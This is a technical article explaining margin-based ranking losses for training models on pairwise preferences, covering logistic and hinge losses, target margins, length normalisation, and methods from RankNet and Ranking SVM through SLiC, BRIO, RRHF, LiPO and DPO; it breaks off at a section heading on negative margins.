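# Margin-based ranking losses for training models from pairwise preferences

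## Preference pairs, ranking losses and the target margin

A margin-based ranking loss is a formula for training a model on comparisons. Each training example contains two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. Training adjusts the model to score the better answer above the worse one by at least a set amount, called the margin. Researchers in machine learning and web search developed the main losses of this kind between 1999 and 2005 to rank documents. Developers of language models now use them after a model has learned to predict text, to steer it towards the answers that people prefer.

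### Pairs and scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's open-source training library, gives the example of the prompt "The sky is" with "blue." as the preferred answer and "green." as the rejected one. Real pairs are seldom this clear. The labels come from human annotators or a language model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating them as ground truth. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeller may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. Any large dataset therefore contains some pairs whose label is arbitrary or backwards.

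A ranking loss needs a number for each answer, and this number usually comes from one of two places. One is a reward model, which rates an answer's quality with a single number. To build one, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe and notes that it discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

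The score can also be the log-probability that the language model itself gives an answer. The model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 and its natural logarithm is about −2.4. Raising this score means making the answer more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, computes its score from such log-probabilities.

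Write *s* for a score of either sort, *x* for the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> for the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one. The score gap is

$$g = s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l).$$

A positive gap means the model ranks the pair correctly. The share of pairs with a positive gap is the model's ranking accuracy.

### Why training cannot simply count mistakes

The number of misordered pairs measures ranking errors directly, but neural networks can't be trained on it by gradient descent. Gradient descent works out how the loss changes when each parameter changes very slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The number of misordered pairs changes only when a pair's gap crosses zero, and there it jumps. If a small step moves a gap from −0.30 to −0.29, the scores have improved but the pair is still misordered, so the loss is unchanged and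 gives gradient descent no direction to move in.

Burges, Ragno and Le described the same problem for the quality measures of web search in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006). These measures depend on the scores only through the sorted order of the results, so their gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. The number of misordered pairs is also hard to minimise without gradient descent. Joachims pointed out in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) that minimising it is NP-hard even when the score is just a weighted sum of features, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

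Training therefore uses a substitute loss that falls as the gap grows and has a usable slope where the model still needs correcting. Burges, Ragno and Le use the term "target cost" for the quantity of interest and "optimisation cost" for the substitute. Lowering the optimisation cost does not always lower the target cost, because a model can reduce its average loss by widening gaps that were already positive, without fixing any misordered pairs.

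### The logistic loss

The most common stand-in starts from a model of how people choose, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every answer has some positive strength, and that the chance of a person preferring it to another answer is its share of their combined strength. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through the algebra. Take each strength to be the exponential of a score, and the share becomes

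$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,y_w)}}{e^{s(x,y_w)} + e^{s(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} = \sigma(g),$$

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The absolute level of the scores has no meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses in its account of reward models. Adding 100 to every score would leave each probability where it was.

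Fitting the model means choosing parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability above:

$$L_{\text{logistic}} = -\log \sigma(g) = \log\left(1 + e^{-g}\right).$$

The loss is 2.13 at a gap of −2, 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.13 at a gap of 2. It keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero, because no finite gap corresponds to a probability of exactly 1.

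To add a target margin *m*, subtract it from the gap:

$$L_{\text{logistic},\,m} = -\log \sigma(g - m).$$

This is equivalent to adding *m* points to the rejected answer's score, so the preferred answer must lead by more than *m* to come out ahead. With *m* = 1, a pair with a gap of 2 has a loss of about 0.31, the same as a pair with a gap of 1 and no margin. Without the margin, its loss would be about 0.13.

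How much reward modeling depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption is debatable. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers in the correct order. The Bradley-Terry loss meets this requirement, but so does an alternative they build from ordinary binary classifiers. On this view, the Bradley-Terry probabilities are convenient but not necessary, though they matter more if someone wants to estimate the model's confidence from the difference between two rewards.

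### The hinge loss

The hinge loss does without probabilities. It is the amount by which the gap falls short of the target margin:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; m - g).$$

Once the gap reaches *m*, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on training. Below *m*, the loss increases linearly as the gap shrinks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives this loss for cross-encoders, models that read a search query and a document together and output a relevance score. The paper's rationale for the cut-off is that the model shouldn't use capacity on pairs it has already separated.

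The margin is nearly essential here. With *m* = 0, the loss becomes max(0, −*g*), which is zero for every correctly ordered pair. It is also zero for a model that has learned nothing and gives all answers the same score. The logistic loss avoids this problem because it equals log 2 at equal scores, and its gradient still pushes the two scores apart.

A target margin also means little unless the scores have a fixed scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every gap ten times larger, so many pairs that fell short of a target of 1 now meet it, even though no ranking has changed. In the hinge option for language models described in an older page of Hugging Face's manual, *DPO Trainer*, the scaling constant beta is the reciprocal of the margin, so a beta of 0.1 requires a gap of at least 10 before scaling.

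### Two meanings of "margin"

The literature uses "margin" for two quantities. The first is the gap that a model has achieved. During training, Hugging Face's library logs the mean difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers as "rewards/margins", and the documentation of the AI company Thinking Machines uses "margin" for the same sort of average. The second is the gap that a loss requires, the *m* in the formulas above. Burges, Ragno and Le used this sense when they described update rules with a built-in margin, which keep pushing two documents' scores apart, even when the documents are already in the right order, until the scores differ by more than the margin.

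*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "margin" for both a number subtracted from the score gap, in its "preference margin loss", and the gap itself, in an exercise where the reader watches whether the "reward margin" grows. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, uses the word more loosely, saying that the plain logistic loss has a margin because it still separates documents with equal scores. "A larger margin gave better results" could therefore refer to a chosen setting or a measurement. Calling the setting the target margin and the measurement the score gap removes the ambiguity.

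### What the target margin does to the gradient

For a single pair, the effect of a constant target margin is simple to work out. The loss depends on the parameters θ only through the gap, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{logistic},\,m} = -\,\sigma(m - g)\,\left[\nabla_\theta s(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta s(x,y_l)\right].$$

The bracket gives the direction in parameter space that widens the gap fastest, and it does not depend on *m*. The margin changes only the weight in front, σ(*m* − *g*), a number between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's gradient. This requires *m* to be constant, because an *m* that varied with the parameters would contribute a gradient of its own.

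The hinge loss has the same bracket, with a weight of 1 when the gap is below the target and 0 when it is above. If the model already orders a pair correctly with a gap of 2, the pair's weight under the logistic loss is σ(−2) = 0.12 without a margin and σ(−1) = 0.27 with *m* = 1. Under a hinge loss with *m* = 1, the weight is zero, so the pair has no effect on training unless its gap falls below 1.

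| Score gap | Logistic, m = 0 | Logistic, m = 1 | Hinge, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |

The logistic weight is largest for badly misordered pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* places the maximum at pairs with similar scores, but the weight there is only 0.5 when *m* = 0. Weighting misordered pairs most is sensible if the labels are right. If a label is backwards, however, a model that ranks the pair correctly will produce a large negative gap, and the loss will give that pair the most weight.

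Adding a margin to the logistic loss raises every pair's weight, but by different factors. The weight of the badly misordered pair in the top row rises by 8%, while that of the pair with a gap of 2 more than doubles. For very large gaps the factor approaches e<sup>m</sup>, about 2.7 when *m* = 1. A training step sums the gradients of many pairs, so the margin can change the direction of the combined gradient even though it doesn't change the direction of any single pair's gradient. A pair with a gap of −2 has more than seven times the weight of a pair with a gap of 2 when there is no margin, but only about three and a half times the weight when *m* = 1. A logistic margin therefore gives a larger share of the total weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly, whereas a hinge loss with the same *m* gives those pairs zero weight once their gap exceeds *m*. If *m* is far larger than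 all the gaps, the two losses behave almost identically, because both give nearly every pair a weight of about 1.

### From rank boundaries to RankNet

The idea of requiring a gap goes back to *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), in which Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer learned from grades such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant". Classification ignores the order of these grades, and ordinary regression requires distances between them, which nobody has measured. Herbrich et al. therefore compared objects two at a time. They proved that the ranking error equals, up to a constant factor, the error of a classifier that decides which member of each pair has the higher grade.

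Herbrich and colleagues then used a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest clearance from the training examples. It penalised any pair in which the preferred item did not outscore the other by at least 1, and it kept the weights of the scoring function small to discourage reaching that gap just by scaling up the scores. They wanted a gap to improve generalisation. For a scoring function that orders all its training pairs correctly, they gave an upper bound on the error on new pairs, which tightens as the smallest gap in the training set grows. In a test on a single medical search query with 107 documents, they trained on 6 to 24 graded documents, and their method misordered fewer of the remaining pairs than a support vector machine that treated the grades as unrelated classes.

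Joachims trained search rankings on clicks because expert relevance judgments were expensive, while search engines recorded clicks for almost nothing. Clicks are a poor measure of absolute quality. Users clicked on average at nearly the same position, between 6.0 and 6.3, for three search functions that people judged to be substantially different. Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons between results. Someone who clicks on results 1, 3 and 7 has probably seen result 2 and passed it over, which implies a preference for result 3 over result 2, and for result 7 over results 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims's algorithm, Ranking SVM, penalises each pair by the amount its score gap falls short of 1, which is the hinge loss with *m* = 1. After a couple of hundred training examples, it outperformed Google for the group of users in the experiment.

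Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, set out to remove limits of both methods. Herbrich and colleagues had placed boundaries between the grades on the scale of scores, which Burges and colleagues considered unnecessarily hard when only an order is needed. They also wanted a loss that would train a neural network by gradient descent, because a previous system could learn only linear mappings, according to Microsoft's *RankNet* retrospective. Their system, RankNet, applied the logistic loss to the difference between two outputs of the network. On artificial rankings produced by a random network, a two-layer RankNet trained on 12,500 examples ordered 97.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 90.1% for a linear one. They also used web data covering 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each.

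RankNet also accepted a target probability for each pair, which could come from the votes of several human judges. The loss is lowest at the score gap that matches this probability. If 88% of judges prefer one document, that gap is about 2, and the loss rises again beyond it. A target margin, by contrast, never penalises a gap for being too wide. Burges and colleagues used hard targets of 0 or 1 in most of their experiments, though. RankNet's loss with hard targets is the logistic loss that reward models use today, with a prompt in place of the query and two answers in place of the documents.

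## Hinge losses on the probabilities of whole answers

RankNet and earlier methods ranked existing documents. A language model generates answers, and the log-probability it assigns to each one can serve as that answer's score. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups applied the hinge loss directly to this score so that one model could both generate and rank answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of one reference answer per prompt and never compares two imperfect answers, so it doesn't teach a model to rank them. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the consequence for BART, a pretrained model that summarises news articles. They had BART write several summaries of each article and picked out the best and the worst. BART gave the best summary a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

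An early attempt to fix this came from speech recognition, where a language model helps pick the correct transcript from a list of candidates. In *Large Margin Neural Language Model*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2018) first tried raising the log-probability of the correct transcript and lowering that of the wrong ones without any limit. Training was unstable. The wrong transcripts dominated the loss, which kept falling below zero, and on held-out data the score gaps were spread evenly around zero. A hinge loss with *m* = 1 solved the problem through its cut-off. On a test set of read newspaper text, the resulting model had a word error rate of 5.56%, compared with 6.34% for a model adapted to the same domain in the usual way.

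### SLiC and BRIO

*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general training stage, called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), that follows pretraining and fine-tuning. "Calibration" here means that better answers should be more probable, which is looser than the usual requirement that a stated probability match how often the model is right.

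The fine-tuned model first writes 15 candidate answers for each training input, using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step. SLiC then measures how similar each candidate is to the reference answer, by comparing the model's internal states for the two texts. Two candidates drawn at random form a preference pair, with the more similar one as the preferred answer. The loss is

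$$L_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr) + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The first part of the loss is the hinge loss with summed log-probabilities as scores. The second part, a regulariser with weight λ, keeps the model near its fine-tuned starting point. Zhao and colleagues tried two regularisers. Cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, raises the probability of the reference answer. KL divergence penalises differences between the next-token probabilities of the model in training and those of the fine-tuned model. Both improved the average ROUGE score (a measure of word overlap with the reference) by about 4.1% across four summarisation datasets, compared with 3.5% without a regulariser.

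SLiC uses a constant target margin chosen by hand. In BRIO, the margin grows with the distance between two candidates in a ranked list. If candidate *i* ranks above candidate *j*, the required gap is (*j* − *i*)λ, where λ is now the margin for one step in rank. BRIO uses 16 candidates per article, so the required gap is λ between the best and second-best candidates and 15λ between the best and worst.

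Zhao and colleagues compared the two designs in their own setup, tuning the margin separately for each. The constant margin improved ROUGE by 4.27% and the rank-based one by 3.49%. A third version, with a margin proportional to the difference in the candidates' similarity to the reference, improved it by 3.63%. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the quality differences. The results are close, though, and the similarity score is only a rough measure of quality.

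Both methods improved on the summarisers of 2022. SLiC used a two-billion-parameter model and a margin of 10 on every task. It raised ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches, from 44.3 to 48.0 on the CNN/DailyMail news dataset and from 28.7 to 32.0 on stories from Reddit. On XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC summaries, the gain was only 0.2. BRIO raised BART's score on CNN/DailyMail from 44.3 to 47.8.

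The gains seem to come from better ranking. When Liu and colleagues increased the beam search from 4 candidates to 100, plain BART's score fell to 42.8 because it could not distinguish the extra candidates from good ones. BRIO's score rose slightly, to 48.2. BRIO also became less overconfident about individual tokens, as its average confidence fell from 0.74 to 0.67 while its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.43. A ranking loss with a margin therefore doesn't have to make a model more confident overall, at least when it is combined with a likelihood loss.

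### SLiC-HF: from reference summaries to human preferences

Similarity to a reference is a poor target when the reference is mediocre. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) kept the SLiC loss with a margin of 1 and replaced the similarity measure with human judgement. They used 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit-post summaries written by other models.

The preference pairs come from one of two methods. The direct method trains on the human-labelled pairs as they are. The sample-and-rank method first trains an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on the human comparisons. The language model then writes eight summaries per post, and the ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament, which yields seven pairs. The regulariser is cross-entropy on either the reference summary or the tournament winner, and the choice of target made little difference. Unlike a KL penalty, cross-entropy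 doesn't require a second copy of the fine-tuned model in memory.

The table gives results for a 770-million-parameter model. The win rate is the share of posts for which the ranking model ranked the generated summary above the human-written reference.

| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
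| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The comparison with further fine-tuning is informative because both sample-based methods used the same ranking model. Learning which summaries were worse, rather than only copying the best one, added about 20 points. The absolute scores overstate how well sample-and-rank did, however, because the model that judged the summaries also labelled its training pairs. In an independent check, human raters compared four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the reference 13% of the time.

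Zhao and colleagues also compared their small model with an earlier six-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores. Raters preferred SLiC-HF in 66% of cases. Its summaries were longer, at 37 words against 33, and the advantage largely disappeared among summaries of similar length. Even so, SLiC-HF matched a much larger model while keeping only one model in memory during training, compared with four in the reinforcement learning setup.

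Length was a particular problem for the direct method. The hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because the human-labelled summaries came from other models and were too unlike what their own model would write. They got the 82.9% in the table by using the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint from during training.

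### Answers of different lengths

Summed log-probabilities tend to be lower for longer answers, because each extra token adds another negative number. Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and two invented answers. The preferred one is "Canberra. It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." The rejected one is "Sydney." Suppose the first has 16 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the second has 2 tokens with an average of −1.5.

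| | Preferred (16 tokens) | Rejected (2 tokens) | Score gap | Hinge loss, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −8 | −3 | −5 | 6 |
| Average log-probability | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The model gives the typical token of the correct answer a probability of 61%, compared with 22% for the typical token of "Sydney.", but the correct answer's summed log-probability is lower by 5, so the pair falls short of the margin by 6. If only one answer changed, training would have to either raise the correct answer's typical token probability to 88% or lower that of "Sydney." to about 1%.

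The opposite error occurs when the short answer is preferred. With the labels swapped, the summed gap is +5 and the loss is zero, so the pair contributes no gradient, even though the model gives the rejected answer a higher average log-probability per token. A fixed margin on sums therefore concentrates training on pairs whose preferred answer is longer. This may have contributed to the longer summaries in SLiC-HF, but human raters also tend to like longer summaries, and the experiments don't separate the two causes.

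In one example from the transcripts of Huang and colleagues, their ordinary language model gave a correct sentence a score of −144.74 and a version with two words missing −144.53. The faulty sentence scored higher because it was shorter. After training with the hinge loss, the model scored the correct sentence higher by 10.

Length normalisation divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens. RRHF (2023) and the later SimPO both do this. BRIO divides by the length raised to a power, which is 2 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 for XSum. With sums, a margin of 1 means that the preferred answer as a whole must be e (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one. With averages, its typical token must be e times as probable, which is a much stricter requirement for a long answer. Margins in different papers are therefore not comparable. SLiC's margin of 10 applies to sums. BRIO's margin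 on CNN/DailyMail is 0.001 per rank, but its scores are also small, with a 60-token summary whose average log-probability is −0.5 scoring about −0.008.

Normalisation also reweights the tokens. In the example above, each token of "Sydney." gets eight times the gradient weight of a token in the longer answer. SLiC worked well without normalisation, probably because its candidates were summaries of the same text by the same model and so had similar lengths. The fine-tuned model's ROUGE fell by 5% when it chose among its candidates without length normalisation. Zhao and colleagues found that normalisation made almost no difference after SLiC training.

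### Why a ranking term needs a likelihood term

Cho (2024) describes a further weakness of hinge losses on log-probabilities in the lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If training lowers both by 10, the loss stays the same, but each answer becomes about 22,000 times less probable. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so the lost probability must go to other texts. Both answers in a preference pair are usually reasonable, and the loss does not discourage the model from moving their probability to gibberish.

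Huang and colleagues' transcripts show the effect. In the case above, the gap moved in the right direction, but the log-probability of the correct sentence fell from −144.74 to −162.61, making it almost 60 million times less probable. Over the whole test set, perplexity, which rises as the model assigns correct text a lower probability, went from 205 to 564. This did little harm because the model only had to choose from a list that the speech recogniser supplied, but it would seriously harm a model that writes its own answers.

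Cho's remedy is to add the negative log-likelihood of both answers:

$$L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr).$$

Making these two answers more probable takes probability away from everything else, including gibberish. When the gap is below the margin, the two losses push the rejected answer's probability in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. If they have equal weight, the combined gradient pushes the preferred log-probability up with weight 1.5 and the rejected one down with weight 0.5. Once the pair meets the margin, the hinge term vanishes and both go up with weight 0.5. If that narrows the gap below *m*, the hinge term returns.

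The cross-entropy terms in SLiC, SLiC-HF and BRIO serve the same purpose but use a different target, usually the reference answer. Results differ on how much a model needs these terms. According to Liu and colleagues, a model trained on BRIO's ranking loss alone can no longer generate text and is useful only for scoring summaries that another model wrote. Their best results came from giving the ranking loss 100 times the weight of the likelihood loss, and a weight of 1,000 was worse. SLiC, by contrast, kept about 85% of its gain without a regulariser. Both methods started from fine-tuned models and used those models' own candidates, so neither the starting model nor the source of candidates explains the difference. The need for a likelihood term probably depends on details such as the scale of the scores and the length of training, whose effects neither paper isolates.

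### RRHF and a margin of zero

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, took the ranking loss from BRIO and removed the margin. Their method collects several answers to a prompt, from the model itself or from any other source, and has a reward model rank them. With *p* for an answer's average log-probability, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \max(0,\; p_l - p_w) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

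They said they dropped the margin because the results were good without it and tuning it took time. These practical reasons don't show that a margin would not have helped.

Equal scores for all answers would satisfy this ranking loss, but the likelihood term keeps raising the best answer's score even after the ranking is correct, which opens a gap between that answer and the others. Among the lower-ranked answers, any positive gap satisfies the loss, however small.

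Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, starting from Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model. The average score from a reward model rose from −1.18 to −1.03, the same as for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. Human raters found the two about equal, with 27 wins for RRHF, 25 for PPO and 48 ties. Without the ranking loss, the score rose only to −1.14, so ranking accounted for most of the improvement. The trained model ranked 62% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 45% for Alpaca and 68% for the reward model that supplied the rankings.

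How well a likelihood term protects a model depends on the term's target. When Yuan and colleagues let the model generate new answers during training, the reward rose sharply to 0.34, but the model produced friendly, empty phrases thanking the user. The likelihood term could not prevent this because its target was whichever sampled answer the reward model scored highest. Adding a KL penalty towards the original model restored sensible text, with a reward of −0.86.

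Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, also combine likelihood with ranking. They call their method MMPO, an abbreviation it shares with the unrelated Margin Matching Preference Optimization. Despite the name, it is not a max-margin method and contains no hinge. Each answer's score *s* is its log-probability plus a bonus, which depends on a frozen reference model and on a hyperparameter for the target difference in reward. The loss in their published code is

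$$L_{\text{MMPO}} = -\log\left(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\right) - \log \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

The second term, the logistic loss, equals log(e<sup>s<sub>w</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>l</sub></sup>) − *s*<sub>w</sub>. The logarithms of the sums cancel, leaving −*s*<sub>w</sub>. Since the bonus does not depend on the parameters being trained, the gradient is that of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer. The rejected answer, the target difference, and β (the weight of the reference model in the bonus) have no effect on it. This would explain why Najafi and Fyshe found MMPO much less sensitive to β than DPO and SimPO.

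### The connection to Ranking SVM

Another way to account for length and the starting model is to score an answer by how much its probability has changed. Cho gives a hinge loss that divides each answer's probability by its probability under an earlier model. He wants to remove the influence of style, such as a preference for long answers, that the earlier model has already learned.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, used the same sort of score to connect these methods with the older work on search. They define an answer's score as

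$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy, the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen reference model. They prove that SLiC with these scores, without its regulariser and with two answers per prompt, is exactly the pairwise hinge loss of Ranking SVM with a margin of 1. DPO corresponds in the same way to the pairwise logistic loss of RankNet. The result for SLiC applies to a later, modified version, since the original has no reference model in its hinge term.

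With these scores, the Canberra pair would begin training with a gap of 0 instead of −5, because the policy and the reference model start out identical. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the log-probability gap must grow by 20 from its starting value to reach a margin of 1. The odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one must therefore increase by a factor of almost 500 million before the hinge loss reaches zero.

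Their experiments also compared the hinge and logistic losses under equal conditions, with a 770-million-parameter model and eight ranked answers per prompt. On Reddit summaries, both losses had a win rate of about 67% against the reference summaries, as judged by a separate language model. On Anthropic's dialogues, the logistic loss had a win rate of 44.8%, compared with 42.1% for the hinge loss.

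## DPO and the margin set by its reference model

LiPO's score comes from DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived DPO from an objective that developers already used for reinforcement learning. DPO's reference model also gives every preference pair its own target margin, which can be negative.

### From a penalised reward to a logistic loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers fit a reward model *r* to preference pairs, then train the policy to earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model:

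$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes it. The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate and discourages the policy from giving the same few high-scoring answers every time.

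Putting the definition of the KL divergence into the objective and collecting terms gives, for one prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\right),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when π equals π<sub>r</sub>, so π<sub>r</sub> is the optimal policy. This policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup> and then rescaled. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 1, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

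Computing π<sub>r</sub> directly is hopeless, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> answers of just 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with *Z*(*x*) cancels. Replacing π<sub>r</sub> with the policy in training turns what remains into LiPO's score *s*, and applying the logistic loss gives

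$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\right).$$

This *s*, equal to β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), is the implicit reward. The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, but minimising it trains the language model itself, without the policy having to generate answers during training. The substitution also loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent every family of such equivalent functions.

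The DPO experiments used models of up to six billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters comparing summaries from the two methods preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

### The reference gap as a target margin

Each implicit reward contains two log-probabilities, one from each model. Grouping the four by model instead of by answer shows where the margin comes from:

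$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta_\theta - \beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

Let Δ<sub>θ</sub> be the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and Δ<sub>ref</sub> the same difference for the reference model. If a response's score is β times its log-probability under the policy, DPO is the logistic loss with a target margin, −log σ(*g* − *m*), where *g* = βΔ<sub>θ</sub> is the difference in scores and *m* = βΔ<sub>ref</sub> is the margin. The margin differs from pair to pair but stays constant during training because the reference model is frozen. If the scores are instead the implicit rewards, the same loss has no margin.

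The Canberra pair had summed log-probabilities of −8 for the correct answer and −3 for "Sydney." Suppose these come from the reference model, so the reference gap is −5, and training has moved the policy gap to −2. The correct answer now has the higher implicit reward, by 3β, so the pair counts as correctly ordered under DPO even though the policy still gives "Sydney." about 7.4 times the probability of the correct answer. Conversely, if the reference gap is 5 and the policy gap is 2, the pair counts as misordered even though the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability.

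In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho replaces the logistic loss with a hinge, max(0, βΔ<sub>ref</sub> − βΔ<sub>θ</sub>), which makes the margin easier to see. He also gives the reference gap its own coefficient. Sharpening the reference model's distribution widens all its gaps without changing its rankings, and the developer can't correct for that with a single β. When the coefficient on the reference gap is large, the hinge trains mostly on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, because those have positive targets. Setting the coefficient to zero removes the margin, as SimPO does before adding a constant margin instead.

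With equal coefficients, Cho's hinge loss is zero for every pair at the start of training, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. DPO, the logistic version, doesn't have this problem, although Cho suspects that it also learns very little at that point. A pair's weight under DPO is σ(βΔ<sub>ref</sub> − βΔ<sub>θ</sub>), which starts at 0.5 for every pair. Oddly, this starting weight is the same whether the model ranks the pair correctly or gets it badly wrong.

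### Why DPO models rank so many pairs wrongly

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most scored below 60% on common datasets. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, two open models trained with DPO, both ranked 42% of pairs correctly by summed log-probability. With length normalisation, the figures were 54% and 53% respectively.

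The objective itself explains only a little of this. If a share α of raters prefers *y*<sub>w</sub>, the optimal policy gap is

$$\Delta^{*} = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

When 75% of raters agree and β is 0.1, the optimal gap is 11 more than the reference gap, so a gap of −5 would become 6. Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would give for a range of β. The median was at least 97% for both models.

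Real training stops far short of that optimum, and the average loss is a poor guide to how many pairs have changed order. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, a pair changes order once its loss falls below 0.47 if its reference gap is −5, but the loss must fall below 0.009 if the gap is −47. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking.

"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. In its experiments, ranking accuracy rose with the win rate while the policy was near the reference model, but later in training the two moved in opposite directions.

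### Whether a negative margin is a fault

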